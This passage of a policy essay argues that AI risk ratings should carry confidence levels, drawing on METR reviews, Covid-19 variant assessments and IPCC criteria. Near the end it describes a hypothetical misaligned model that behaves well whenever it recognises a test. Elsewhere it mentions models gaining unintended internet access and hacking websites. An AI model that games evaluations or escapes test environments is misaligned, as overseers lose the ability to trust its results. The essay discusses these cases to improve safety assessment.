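The correction also shows that a reported risk level can change even when the actual risk it describes has not. Anthropic revised the level because it had learned more about what the risk had been in February.

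### METR separates the conclusion from its support

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found some of the supporting claims weak.

Two months later, METR (2026) was harsher about the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. It wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and criticized the rigor of the overall argument and Anthropic's interpretation of some results.

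| | View of the conclusion | View of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, reviewed in March 2026 | Agreed with "very low but not negligible" | Some supporting claims weak |
| Automated research, reviewed in May 2026 | Would probably have disagreed with "very low" on the evidence in the report, but later evidence showed the model could not do such research | Inadequate |

The second row shows how a conclusion can be right for reasons other than those given for it. By May, METR had seen evidence that Opus 4.6 was incapable of the research in question, which was reassuring about the danger from that model. But there was still reason to worry about how far to trust Anthropic's next assessment, because the same method would be applied to a stronger model and later evidence might not support the conclusion.

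The rating for automated research, "very low", was also the only one of the four February ratings without a qualifier. Two weeks before its new policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) had written that "confidently ruling out" a related threshold "is becoming increasingly difficult". The two statements are compatible, since that threshold concerned the work of entry-level researchers and the February rating concerned catastrophe. But readers could not tell from the table that the company found any part of the subject hard to judge.

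METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drops a complaint about how Anthropic had presented survey evidence, but still concludes that the support was inadequate. Because METR had listed its objections separately, it could withdraw one and show that the rest were enough to justify that conclusion.

Anthropic's policy now asks outside reviewers for this separation. A reviewer in its formal process must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim. A reviewer could find the reasoning strong but disagree with the result, or find it weak but agree, and a single score for the whole report would hide that difference.

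How far readers can rely on a review depends on the terms on which it was done. Anthropic gave METR additional, unpublished material for the review of the February report's section on automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can test its reasoning but have to take its facts largely on trust.

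Anthropic also had the right to veto that review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The right of veto still matters, because the public cannot learn from a review that a company blocks. Under Anthropic's formal process, reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have demanded an outside review of the August edition but had not done so when that edition came out.

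### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

Developers also express doubt in how they handle a model. In a precautionary classification, a developer applies the protections meant for a dangerous model because it cannot rule out that the model has the dangerous ability.

The cheapest tests can give evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but they cannot show that it has one. If a model cannot answer textbook questions about biology, it is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. If it answers them all, it might be able to help, or it might fail at the practical steps that no textbook covers. Finding out takes slower and more expensive studies, and meanwhile the developer has a product ready to release.

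Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for stronger protections with every earlier model, but in May 2025 it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 with those protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, without having determined that the model required them. The main concern was that the model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

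OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by more than 100 experts, describes a wider pattern in which several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help.

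Stronger safeguards can be worth their cost even when a model probably lacks the dangerous ability. Suppose they cost 1 unit and would prevent an expected loss of 50 if the model has the ability. They are then worth having whenever the probability of that ability is above 2 percent. A developer may therefore classify a model as "High" whether the probability is 3 percent or 60 percent, and the public sees the same word. The 2007 Iran estimate used "cannot rule out" in much the same way.

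A precautionary "High" is easy to misread. Critics may cite it as proof that a company has released a model that can help make weapons. Others may dismiss it as mere caution, although the company has usually seen enough to be worried. Both would learn more from the reason for the classification, especially whether the tests came close to showing the ability or simply became too easy.

Google DeepMind's framework builds in some caution by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that a model can trigger a closer look before anyone concludes that it is dangerous. Anthropic's original policy had a similar buffer, meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts in one area. A safety margin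 depends on an estimate of how fast the risk can grow, so uncertainty in that estimate makes the margin uncertain too.

Developers now respond to doubt with more than added safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in cybersecurity, Axios reported. Anthropic determined in February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its automated-research threshold for entry-level work, but published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The old policy would have required a case of that kind, along with other measures, only after a model crossed the threshold.

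Precaution also depends on where the threshold is. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams. It now covers models that could stand in for scarce human experts, a change Anthropic said better tracked the threat it was concerned about. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic described one judgment, apparently about this threshold, as "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. By the August edition, Anthropic held that its models might give such help but did not meet the new threshold.

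Under the old wording, a model that gave significant help would have crossed the threshold. Thezvi considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. The published answer is still that no model has crossed the threshold, even though the wording has changed, and readers could not have learned of the change from a confidence level attached to that answer.

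Even a cautious classification protects people only where the safeguards are running. Anthropic first used its stronger protections in May 2025, with Opus 4, and the gap on the contractor platforms began that month. The company had been careful about its doubts over what the model could do, but for the next eleven months it did not think to question whether the safeguards were running on those platforms.

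## Should an AI risk level carry its own confidence rating?

If Anthropic had printed a confidence rating beside its misalignment risk level in August 2026, readers could have seen whether the level rose because the company had found new dangers or because it had become less sure of its assessment. Public health agencies have already published risk levels with confidence ratings, and their Covid-19 assessments show how this helps readers and how it can go wrong. There is a good case for AI developers doing the same, provided they explain the rating and follow a rule about what they must do when confidence is low.

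### How Omicron's ratings changed

In 2021 British health officials rated each new variant of the Covid-19 virus on several properties, such as how easily it spread and whether vaccines still worked against it. Each property had a color and a confidence level. Public Health England's *Risk assessment framework for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021) defined the confidence levels:

- Low: little or poor evidence, conflicting expert views, or no experience with similar incidents.
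- Moderate: adequate evidence, such as consistent results that had not appeared in journals, or the opinion of at least two trusted experts.
- High: good evidence from several verified sources, with experts in agreement and experience of similar incidents.

Like the IPCC's confidence levels, these combine the quality of the evidence with agreement among experts.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021) gave early ratings of the Omicron variant on 3 December. This was the entry for vaccines, with the finding paraphrased:

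| Property | Color | Confidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine-derived immunity | Red | Low | Omicron's mutations may weaken the protection that vaccines give, but no data confirm this yet |

The agency knew that Omicron had mutations at all four sites where antibodies attach to a key part of the virus, but it had no tests of vaccinated people's blood and no data on how often vaccinated people fell ill. It still chose a red rating, and used the confidence level to show how little evidence it had.

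Five days later, the UK Health Security Agency merged vaccine and natural immunity into one property, "immune evasion", and raised its confidence to moderate because Omicron's early spread was consistent with some loss of protection. By 22 December, laboratory tests, reinfection rates and data on vaccinated people had all confirmed the loss. In January, the agency became confident that adults with Omicron were less likely to need hospital care than adults with the earlier Delta variant.

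| Date | Immune evasion | Severity of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Red, low confidence | Insufficient data |
| 8 December 2021 | Red, moderate confidence | Insufficient data |
| 22 December 2021 | Red, high confidence | Green, low confidence |
| 12 January 2022 | Red, high confidence | Adults: green, high confidence. Children: amber, low confidence |

The colors for immune evasion did not show that the evidence changed in December. In less than three weeks, the agency went from examining mutations to measuring how well vaccines worked.

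The agency was also right to express low confidence in its transmissibility rating, which rested partly on a prediction that failed. On 3 December it reported that, according to computer models, Omicron might attach to human cells far more strongly than any other variant, but laboratory work had not borne this out by 22 December. The rating was amber with low confidence on all four dates. The agency had high confidence that Omicron was outgrowing Delta, but could not tell how much of this came from easier spread and how much from evading immunity.

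Confidence does not always rise with time. *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern and variants under investigation in England* (2021), a briefing from 7 May, gave Delta's vaccine rating low confidence. Seven weeks later, Public Health England's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021) gave it high confidence. But confidence in Delta's severity was still low on 23 July, when small numbers limited what the agency could learn from its analysis of deaths. That month the agency also changed its finding on natural immunity from laboratory evidence of evasion to evidence of more reinfections, but kept its confidence at low.

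### Problems an AI version could inherit

The British scheme was flawed because its levels partly measured the strength of the evidence, which the confidence rating was supposed to measure. Under the May 2021 framework, a variant's vaccine rating had four levels. The second required structural data suggesting a difference, the third required laboratory evidence that the variant could evade vaccines, and the fourth required evidence of vaccines failing in people. A variant could therefore rise two levels simply because scientists had finished their studies. The agency had apparently revised these criteria or departed from them when it rated Omicron red on mutations alone.

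It also handled missing evidence in two ways. In early December it left the severity rating blank and wrote "insufficient data". In January it wrote the same words about severity in children but rated it amber with low confidence. A parent could reasonably have read amber as a finding that Omicron was moderately dangerous to children. An AI developer would need to decide in advance whether an untested risk gets a blank, a middle rating or a high one.

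It also matters whether assessors rate confidence or uncertainty. Public Health Ontario (2022) rated the risk of greater Omicron transmission as high "with a low degree of uncertainty", and the risk of greater severity as moderate with a high degree of uncertainty. Assessors using the Government of Canada's *COVID-19* methods for rating variants also rated uncertainty, and could call it low only if experts agreed. "Low" next to a risk level therefore meant good evidence in Canada and poor evidence in Britain. AI companies could easily cause the same confusion if they chose different words.

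### Less risk, based on less information

The World Health Organization's rapid risk assessments come closer to what an AI developer would publish, because they end in one overall level. WHO uses a standard method for them, whatever the source of the danger. WHO's *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment* (2024), dated 31 December, opens with this entry:

| Overall risk | Confidence in available information |
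|---|---|
| High | Moderate |

WHO also explained that it rated the risk to human health "high" by combining a likelihood rating ("likely") with a consequence rating ("moderate"). Readers therefore had separate ratings for likelihood, severity, risk level and confidence. The overall confidence rating was slightly inconsistent, though, appearing as "low to moderate" in the text and "moderate" in the box.

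By September 2025 WHO had lowered its risk rating to moderate and its confidence rating to low, according to *Long Term #Risk #Assessment* (2025), a blog's copy of the summary. Deaths and hospital admissions had fallen, but so had the amount of information. An average of 173 countries a week reported deaths in the first half of 2022, compared with 40 three years later. Countries shared 88,903 genetic sequences of the virus in the first half of 2025, less than a fifth of the number a year earlier.

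This combination should make a reader ask whether deaths fell or countries stopped counting them. *Long Term Rapid #Risk #Assessment, Acute Event of Potential Public Health Concern* (2026), which reproduces the summary of the next assessment, acknowledges the difficulty and adds that deaths continued to fall in the countries that had kept up their reporting, which were mainly rich. This is good reason to think the fall was real in those countries, though it shows less about poorer ones.

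In a footnote to the September ratings, WHO wrote that poor information "may increase the overall perceived risk", so confidence was not fully separate from the risk level. WHO did not say how large this increase might be, and readers cannot tell whether "moderate" already included an increase for the missing data. They also cannot tell whether Anthropic's "low" includes a similar adjustment.

WHO's overview pages for its next two assessments, *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment- Version 9* and *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment- Version 10* (2026), keep the risk at moderate but give no confidence level. Someone who reads only the overview learns that uncertainty persists, but not whether confidence has risen or fallen.

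CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported that WHO rated the risk of the XFG variant escaping immunity as low, but had low confidence in that rating because few countries were sequencing the virus and only one study had tested how well antibodies recognized the variant. AI developers will often have similarly little evidence for a low risk rating when they release a new model.

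### Three AI claims under the IPCC's rules

An AI assessor also has to decide which claims can support a likelihood. The criteria that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for climate authors in 2010 can help. The ratings that follow are illustrations, and no expert panel has issued them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

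A trial of this size could miss an important effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the novices had AI help, and that it doubled the share who finished from 10 to 20 percent. About 8 people would finish without help and 15 with it. If the help were useless, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so researchers would not normally call the result significant. A trial this small would miss a real doubling more often than not.

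The trial does make very large effects less plausible. An assessor could use its data to state a range for the effect under criterion D, for example "Mid-2025 models are unlikely to have more than tripled the share of novices who complete these tasks (medium confidence)." The assessor has to state the confidence level because a single trial does not justify "high".

Governments care more about the broader question of whether current models help novices make biological weapons. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and completing a core set of tasks is not the same as making a weapon. An assessor would probably have to report "limited evidence, low agreement" for the broader claim and give no likelihood.

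**AI raises the number of cyberattacks.** In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had risen more than sevenfold.

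The Japanese figure counts reported breaches from every cause, and companies may report more of them when the subject is in the news. Nobody knows how many there would have been without AI, so the figure doesn't show that AI multiplied attacks by seven. But the direction of the effect is fairly clear, and there is a plausible mechanism, since attackers can now hand tedious work to software. This fits criterion B, where the direction is known but the size is not. An assessor could state medium or high confidence that AI has increased the number of attacks without estimating the increase.

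Forecasters could assign a likelihood to a narrower claim, such as "Japan's regulator will receive more than 5,000 such reports next year", and later check whether they were right, because the claim specifies a count, a place and a period.

The claim that a developer could lose control of an advanced system is almost impossible to refute because of the word "could". The phrase "up to 50%" caused a similar problem in a claim about African crop yields. A testable version of the AI claim would specify a time period and define loss of control, for example as a system causing serious harm that its developer cannot stop.

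The criteria advise rating causes and effects separately, which helps here. Anthropic's models have gained unintended internet access and hacked real websites, which establishes that models can get out of a test environment. It is much harder to judge whether a future model would resist being shut down and whether it would succeed. Researchers have some experimental results from current models but no experience with the systems that worry them most, and they disagree about how far the results apply to those systems.

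Loss of control falls under criterion A, which covers poorly understood processes. The assessor would report "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain which conditions would make a loss of control more or less probable. A survey of experts could produce a number, but that number would rest on the same limited evidence.

| Claim | Criterion | What an assessor could report |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models helped novices complete certain laboratory tasks | D | A range with a likelihood and medium confidence |
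| Current models help novices make biological weapons | A | Evidence and agreement only |
| AI has increased the number of cyberattacks | B | Confidence in the direction, without a size |
| A developer will lose control of an advanced system within a stated period | A | Evidence and agreement only |

The two claims with the worst consequences therefore get no likelihood under the IPCC's rules. That is honest, but a regulator still has to decide whether to allow a release. US intelligence rules suit regulators better because they encourage analysts to give a rough probability even when the evidence is weak.

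### Anthropic's rating, rewritten

In August, Anthropic rated misalignment risk with a single word, "low", and gave several pages of argument. The following illustration shows how it could have summarized those pages. The wording is not Anthropic's, and the confidence level and last sentence are invented.

"Misalignment risk: low. Confidence: low.

Our arguments alone would probably support a risk rating of 'very low'. We chose 'low' because our models gained unintended internet access during tests and we did not notice at the time, so we may have missed other problems. Our confidence in this rating is low because much of the argument assumes that the models cannot hide their abilities. The main errors we can think of would mean the risk is higher than we stated. Tests that the models cannot recognize as tests would do most to change our rating.

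A reader of this version knows that the level already includes an upward allowance for doubt. The next report would also be easier to interpret. If Anthropic then published "low" with high confidence, readers would know that it had investigated and found the risk to be about as high as it had feared. A change to "very low" with high confidence would mean that the worry had been unfounded. Without a confidence rating, a second "low" in a row could mean either that Anthropic had confirmed the risk or that it had learned nothing.

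With the rewrite, Anthropic would still have to define its risk levels, because a confidence rating attached to an undefined word is hard to check.

The benefit of raising a risk level to reflect doubt also depends on whether the higher level leads to different action. Suppose a rule allows a company to release a model at "low" or below and requires an outside review at "medium" or above. If the company raised the level from "very low" to "low" because of its doubt, it could still release the model without an outside review.

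If an AI risk level had its own confidence rating, a rule could use the level to determine the safeguards and the confidence rating to determine how much more the developer must investigate.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Release with normal safeguards | Release with extra monitoring, and complete specified tests by a deadline |
| High risk | Restrict the model | Restrict the model, and test whether the restriction is necessary |

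If the developer missed the deadline, the level could automatically rise to "medium", which would trigger the outside review. The tests should be ones whose results might change what the developer does.

### Keeping one label and adding a margin

Some would prefer to leave out the confidence rating and make the risk level itself more cautious, as Anthropic did when it moved from "very low" to "low". This is simpler for a minister or a journalist, who needs to remember only a single, cautious rating.

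The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a more formal version. Developers who sign it decide in advance what level of each major risk they will accept, and must keep a safety margin below that limit. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model's abilities improve after the assessment, that the tests did not bring out its full abilities, or that the safeguards fail. Developers must describe the margin to the EU's AI Office and name the conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

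Suppose a developer scores a dangerous ability from 0 to 100 and decides that 60 is the highest score it can accept. With a margin of 10, it has to act once a model scores 50, so a model that scores 45 would pass.

A fixed margin adds the same amount to every score of 45, however well the model was tested. One model might have had six months of tests by several independent teams, and another a week of tests by its own developer. If the margin added is 10 for well-tested models and 20 for poorly tested ones, the first model counts as 55 and passes, while the second counts as 65 and fails. The second model's developer has a reason to test it properly, because better evidence could reduce the margin.

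A developer can use a confidence rating to set the size of the margin it adds to a risk score, and publish both the rating and the margin. It must avoid counting the same doubt twice. If the developer has already raised the score from 45 to 55 because the tests were short, adding a further 20 points for the same reason would make the model look more dangerous than anyone believes it is.

A margin has a different drawback if the public can't see it. The detailed report goes to the AI Office, so the public may learn only that the developer judged the risk acceptable. They would be in the same position as WHO's readers, who knew that poor information might have raised the risk level but not by how much.

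### Published proposals

Few people have argued for or against a shared vocabulary of confidence for AI. The clearest opportunity to introduce one is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025 to report on AI every year. People often compare it to the IPCC. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier scientific panels for lessons the new panel could use. It recommends that such panels highlight where uncertainty calls for precaution, where it calls for more research, and where it calls for adaptable policies.

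To do this, the panel would need a consistent way to tell readers which kind of uncertainty it means. But the three key recommendations by Velasco and colleagues deal with independence, a wider range of expertise, and the volume of evidence panels now have to handle, not with standard terms for likelihood or confidence.

Velasco and colleagues also argue that AI needs faster reports than traditional panels produce. The Omicron ratings suggest that calibrated language can be applied quickly, although the IPCC applies it over several years and then defends it line by line in front of governments. British officials revised their Omicron ratings after five days, with one table and a short explanation for each property.

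For companies, the nearest proposal concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that these arguments often conclude flatly that a system is safe, which nobody can claim with certainty. They tried to attach a degree of confidence to an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, although trying to produce them could improve the argument. They use "confidence" to mean the probability that a claim is true, which the IPCC would class as likelihood. If an AI panel and the developers it reviews used the word in these two senses, they would repeat the confusion that led the IPCC to remove numbers from its confidence scale.

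AI developers will have to state risk levels on weak evidence, so they need a way to show that the evidence is weak. The InterAcademy Council argued against a separate confidence scale on the grounds that researchers should give a probability only if they trust the evidence. That argument works for a climate panel, which can decline to give a probability. But a developer about to release a model has to rate its risk, because releasing it already implies a judgment that the risk is acceptable.

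### Objections and replies

Low confidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. Defense Secretary Hegseth used the label to dismiss the first report on the Iran strikes, and a company could do the same with a worrying test result. But when Public Health Ontario was still highly uncertain about Omicron's severity, it reported that several governments were already closing indoor venues and limiting gatherings because hospitals might not cope. Good evidence that the variant was spreading was enough for them to act. An AI rule can remove the excuse by stating that low confidence never reduces the safeguards a risk level requires, and that only new evidence about the risk can.

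Developers would be rating their own evidence, and they have an obvious interest in rating it highly. They already choose their own risk levels, so a confidence rating would not create this conflict of interest, but it could make a weak assessment look more rigorous than it is. Definitions of the confidence levels help if they refer to things outsiders can check. Public Health England, for example, required several verified sources for "high" confidence. An AI equivalent might bar developers from claiming high confidence until an outside team has repeated their main tests. METR's reviews show that outsiders can judge a conclusion and its support separately, although what they can judge is limited by what the company lets them see.

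Adding a margin to the score, with its size set by the confidence rating, mostly answers rule-writers' objection that they need a single value. Without the margin, a finding of "probably not, with low confidence" leaves everyone free to argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the example above, a score of 45 became 55 or 65 depending on the confidence rating, and the threshold of 60 gave a definite result for both. The sizes of the margins are a matter of judgment, and a developer that wants to release a model will prefer small ones. But it has to choose them before it knows the score, which makes it harder to pick whatever margins would allow the release.

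A more serious difficulty is that some models can recognize tests. Unlike a virus under study, a misaligned model might behave well whenever it detects a test. Suppose that such a model misbehaves in half of the tests it does not recognize, and that a developer runs 20 tests. If the model recognizes none of them, its chance of passing all 20 is about one in a million. If it has a 90 percent chance of recognizing each test, that chance rises to about 36 percent.

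The developer would see 20 good results in all three cases. The evidence would look strong in amount and consistency, and a careless assessor would report high confidence. That rating could do harm by lending credibility to exactly the results that a deceptive model would produce. Mastrandrea and colleagues offer some protection, because they consider evidence most robust when several *independent* lines of it agree. Twenty tests that a model could recognize in the same way are little more than one line of evidence. Studying the model's internal workings or watching what it does in ordinary use could provide others. Without another line of evidence, the developer should report low confidence, however many tests the model has passed.

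This also limits how useful a low confidence rating is for prompting more work, because extra tests of the same kind would not raise the developer's confidence. The requirement should therefore name the missing type of evidence, as the British agency did when it listed the blood tests and vaccine data it was waiting for.

Readers may ignore the confidence rating or misread it. In the experiments on intelligence reports, people let confidence levels shift their estimate of the probability. If they do the same with AI risk, the direction of the mistake will depend on the risk level. They may take "low risk, low confidence" to mean that the risk is somewhat higher than stated, which does little harm, but they may also take "high risk, low confidence" to mean that the risk is lower, and relax. The safeguards should therefore follow from the rule, not from each reader's interpretation of the two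 labels.

A stated reason should help as well, since it helped in Duke's experiments when labels and numbers did not. The British ratings had a reason beside each label, usually a short paragraph. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials or journalists understand AI risk better in that format. A cheap experiment could show one group "low", another "low risk, low confidence", and a third the same two labels with the reason, then ask each group how large the risk is and what the developer should do next.
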